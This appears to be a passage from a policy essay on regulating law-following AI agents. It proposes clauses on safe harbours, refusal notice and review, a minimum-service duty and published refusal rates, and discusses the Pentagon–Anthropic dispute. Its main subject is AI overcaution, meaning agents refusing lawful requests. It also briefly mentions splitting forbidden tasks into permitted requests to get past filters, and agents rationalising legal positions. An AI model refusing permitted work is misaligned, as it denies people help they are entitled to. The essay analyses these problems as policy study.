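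The exemption deals with the most serious objection, that a single mistake about a biological weapon could do more harm than many thousands of wrongful refusals. Anthropic's temporary block on almost all biology questions would have needed such an exemption. If the exemption had a time limit, a company less eager than Anthropic to narrow its block would also have to do so, unless it could persuade the regulator that it still couldn't separate dangerous questions from harmless ones.

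Partial help can also cause problems. A half-completed tax return may be worse than none, so an agent should tell the user what it will leave out before it starts. A criminal can also split a forbidden task into a series of permitted requests, so the company should be free to consider related requests together.

### A safe harbour for helping as well as refusing

> A company owes no penalty for its agent's decision to carry out or decline a request if the agent judged reasonably from the facts it had and the company recorded that judgment. This protection does not cover knowing violations, excuse a failed test, or prevent injured people from recovering their losses.

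American law protects a bank when it reports a customer, but usually not if it then keeps the customer's account open. Lawmakers would repeat that mistake if they gave AI companies a safe harbour only for refusing requests.

The safe harbour matters most when it is unclear whether a request is legal. Suppose a landlord asks for help drafting a notice under a new housing law that no court has interpreted, and the agent estimates a 2 per cent chance that the notice is illegal. The safe harbour lets the agent draft the notice, explain the doubt and record its reasoning. Without it, the company has to worry about that 2 per cent chance however carefully the agent reads the statute.

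An AI agent can write a persuasive legal memo for almost anything. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this problem when they ask how to tell a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law from a rationalisation. They add that if the agent decides by predicting how a court would rule, the prediction would have to exclude improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Prediction also works badly for AI agents working for the government, because courts are unlikely ever to hear cases about many of the rules that bind officials.

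An examiner could check for rationalisation by reversing the parties. If the agent reads a lease clause one way for the landlord and the opposite way for the tenant, it isn't interpreting the law in good faith. Writing the best argument for each side is ordinary legal work, but the agent's judgment of what the law permits shouldn't depend on which side it works for.

The clause also protects refusals, but it covers only individual decisions, so a timid company could not use it to excuse a failed test. The company could defend one mistaken refusal by producing its record, but it could not defend a 2 per cent refusal rate where the limit is 0.1 per cent.

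### Notice and a quick review

> An agent that declines a request on legal grounds must tell the user at once, identify the law or company policy it applied, and explain how to get a review. The company must finish the review within one working day. It may withhold its reason only if disclosure would help someone commit a serious offence or reveal an investigation.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that institutions could require AI systems to justify high-stakes decisions, but they caution that current methods of explaining their outputs are often unreliable. The reasons an agent gives for a refusal may not be what caused it. The notice should therefore identify something the company can verify, such as which filter stopped the request and which written rule that filter enforces.

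Rights of appeal did little to change British banks' policies, partly because few customers used them. Similarly, YouTube's automatic system made more than 700 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021, and uploaders disputed fewer than 1 per cent of them. They won about 60 per cent of those disputes, or some 2.2 million. Many others with a good case presumably never disputed the claim.

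Even a few reviews could matter to an AI company, though, because it earns so little on each request. If a review costs $5 and one refused user in 100 asks for one, each refusal costs the company 5 cents on average, more than twice its 2-cent margin. In the earlier example with a $500,000 penalty, the company would lose 3.1 cents by reviewing and serving a request, so it would refuse if refusing were free. If refusing costs 5 cents, the company loses less by serving the request.

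A company could escape this cost by having the same model approve its own refusals in a fraction of a second. The statute should require a person or a separately tested system to do the review. It should require a person whenever the company has suspended an account. The company would also need protection, such as a daily limit for each user, from people who demand reviews in bulk to probe its filters.

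Reviewers also need someone to settle disputed points of law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets a statute, which would magnify the effect of that judge's mistakes or eccentric philosophy. They suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first. This would also protect lawful users, because one judge who wrongly ruled a common act illegal could otherwise make every agent refuse to help with it.

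### A minimum-service duty

> A company whose agent has more than [50 million] users must carry out lawful requests for listed practical tasks, such as completing an official form, explaining a legal right or finding security flaws in the user's own computer. The company may charge its usual price and need not express any opinion.

This clause is the most intrusive of the seven, and none of the legal scholars discussed here proposes it. It is modeled on the basic bank account, which works best for small, predictable needs, so it covers a list of tasks rather than every lawful request. The clause gives the company a reason to serve people even when they are unprofitable and every competitor turns them away.

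The duty should fall on whichever large company decides to refuse a request. If a tenants' advice service runs on another company's model and that company's filter blocks a question, that company should be responsible for the refusal. A small firm that sells a mathematics tutor for children should not have to explain housing law. A developer that publishes a model for others to run should also be exempt, since it never receives the requests.

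In the United States, a company would probably argue that the clause compels it to speak. The Supreme Court held in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites expressing messages she rejected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a platform's selection of posts as potentially protected expression.

Courts have not settled whether an AI system's answers are anyone's speech. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report discusses a 2025 case in which a federal trial court declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The court took seriously the view that this protection depends on a human's expressive choice. If higher courts agree, the objection becomes much weaker. The objection is also stronger for a political essay than for a parking-permit form, which is why the clause covers only practical tasks. Kolt and colleagues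 note that free-speech law could also rule out some restrictions on AI systems, so a company might use it against the mandate.

A company might also have reasonable objections unrelated to speech, such as not wanting to carry out a lawful but cruel request. Ordinary businesses can usually choose their work, but legislatures have made exceptions for some services that people can't easily do without, including basic bank accounts. The case for another exception will be stronger if AI agents become the normal way to deal with a tax office or a landlord, but for now most people can still fill in the forms themselves.

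### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

The Pentagon has already demanded an AI system with no restrictions beyond the law. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then insisted that September on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security, Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

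In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred contractors from using its products in Pentagon work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. The statute covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Cambridge workshop's example of an overcautious weapon illustrates a similar worry. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the statute to cover threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

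In August, a California court had set aside a parallel designation made under a narrower law, which requires a threat from an adversary. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". The appeals case continues. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

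In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, drafted a similar demand for AI suppliers. Under the draft, quoted in Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), an AI system "must not refuse" a task because of its supplier's discretionary policies, and the government could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause took effect on 19 October and applies to fewer contracts. It still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

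Anthropic adopted its two restrictions as policy, so they don't show how fear of liability affects refusals, but the dispute is relevant to drafting a duty to serve. "Lawful" covers everything a legislature hasn't yet prohibited, including uses of new technology it has never considered, so a duty to fulfil every lawful request would stop a company from setting any limit before the law did. The Pentagon's position has some merit in its own case, because an elected government, unlike a private supplier, is accountable for how it fights. That argument doesn't extend to ordinary customers, who aren't accountable to anyone for how they use an agent.

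The appeals court's reasoning could also cause problems for a law-following mandate. O'Keefe and colleagues most want law-following agents in government, and a company would build them by training them to refuse illegal orders. If the supply-chain statute depends on what a supplier does and not why, an official might use it to exclude an agent for such a refusal. No court has decided such a case, but a mandate should state that the refusals it requires are not grounds for exclusion.

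The statute could also require suppliers to disclose their other restrictions before a customer signs. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether their contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Early disclosure might have made Claude's behaviour more predictable, though it would not have settled whether the restrictions were right.

### Published refusal data and a regulator that examines both errors

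> Twice a year, a company must publish independently checked estimates of how often, in each listed field, its agent refuses lawful requests and carries out unlawful ones. The regulator must examine both rates and report on them to the legislature.

Nobody could reliably count banks' wrongful refusals. AI companies can measure wrongful refusals by their own agents, but they can also choose which results to publish. If they published comparable figures, a hospital or law firm could avoid an agent that refuses too much of its work, and the company selling that agent would lose sales.

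Kolt and colleagues would give outside researchers access to the instructions that govern an AI system and have companies report incidents of "legal misalignment". Their definition covers systems that break the law and systems that apply legal principles inappropriately or harmfully. A wrongful refusal arguably fits the second part, but a company could easily read the term to mean only illegal acts, so the statute should mention refusals expressly. It should also count a request as refused if a filter blocks it or sends it to a weaker model that can't do the job.

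Insurers could use the figures too. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report explains that liability makes AI companies safer only if their insurers can price the risk or help to reduce it. It adds that insurers seem to have had little success with cybersecurity. An insurer with no data on penetration testing might insist that its clients avoid the subject, much as correspondent banks discouraged their respondents from serving money transmitters.

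Criminals would learn from the published figures which agents refuse least, but they can already find this out by trying several, and broad rates don't show which wording avoids a refusal. The regulator could keep the figures for weapons and similar subjects confidential.

It will be harder to make the regulator care about wrongful refusals as well as unlawful help. When an agent helps a fraudster, newspapers will question the regulator, but few will report that an agent refused to help a widow contest a bill. Bank examiners had the same lopsided incentive. A separate office for wrongful refusals, with its own budget and a right to comment before the regulator imposes a penalty, would at least employ some people whose job is to notice such cases, though it might still lose most of its arguments after a scandal.

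### Which clauses to pass first

If a legislature could pass only one of the seven clauses, it should choose liability for bad design. The others can't make up for a huge penalty on every missed violation. In the AI company's example, a $1 billion penalty would produce an expected loss of about $100 on each request, even after review. No regulator will offset that by charging the company $100 each time its agent wrongly declines to fix a spreadsheet. If a careful company is unlikely to be penalized, cheap review and the wish to keep customers give it good reasons to fulfill lawful requests.

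The test of both errors should come second. Without it, a court or regulator would probably judge a company's care by its agent's illegal acts alone, and the design that refused the most requests would look the most careful. The test also keeps companies from using the first clause to excuse carelessness, because an agent that carries out too many unlawful requests fails too. Publishing the data should come third, since it takes little extra work once companies are running the tests and would show whether the limits are set badly.

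Under these three clauses, a person whose urgent request was wrongly refused would still have no remedy, so notice and review are the best addition. The safe harbour partly duplicates the limit on liability, although it would help where the law is unsettled. A ban on category refusals is easy to evade unless the test covers the right fields.

The minimum-service duty can wait until after the first statute, which O'Keefe and colleagues want to be "minimally viable", preventing some of the worst outcomes while leaving companies able to experiment. Including the duty from the start would invite a constitutional challenge before anyone knew whether the duty was necessary. The published data could show whether it is, by revealing whether some lawful users get the same refusal from every large company.
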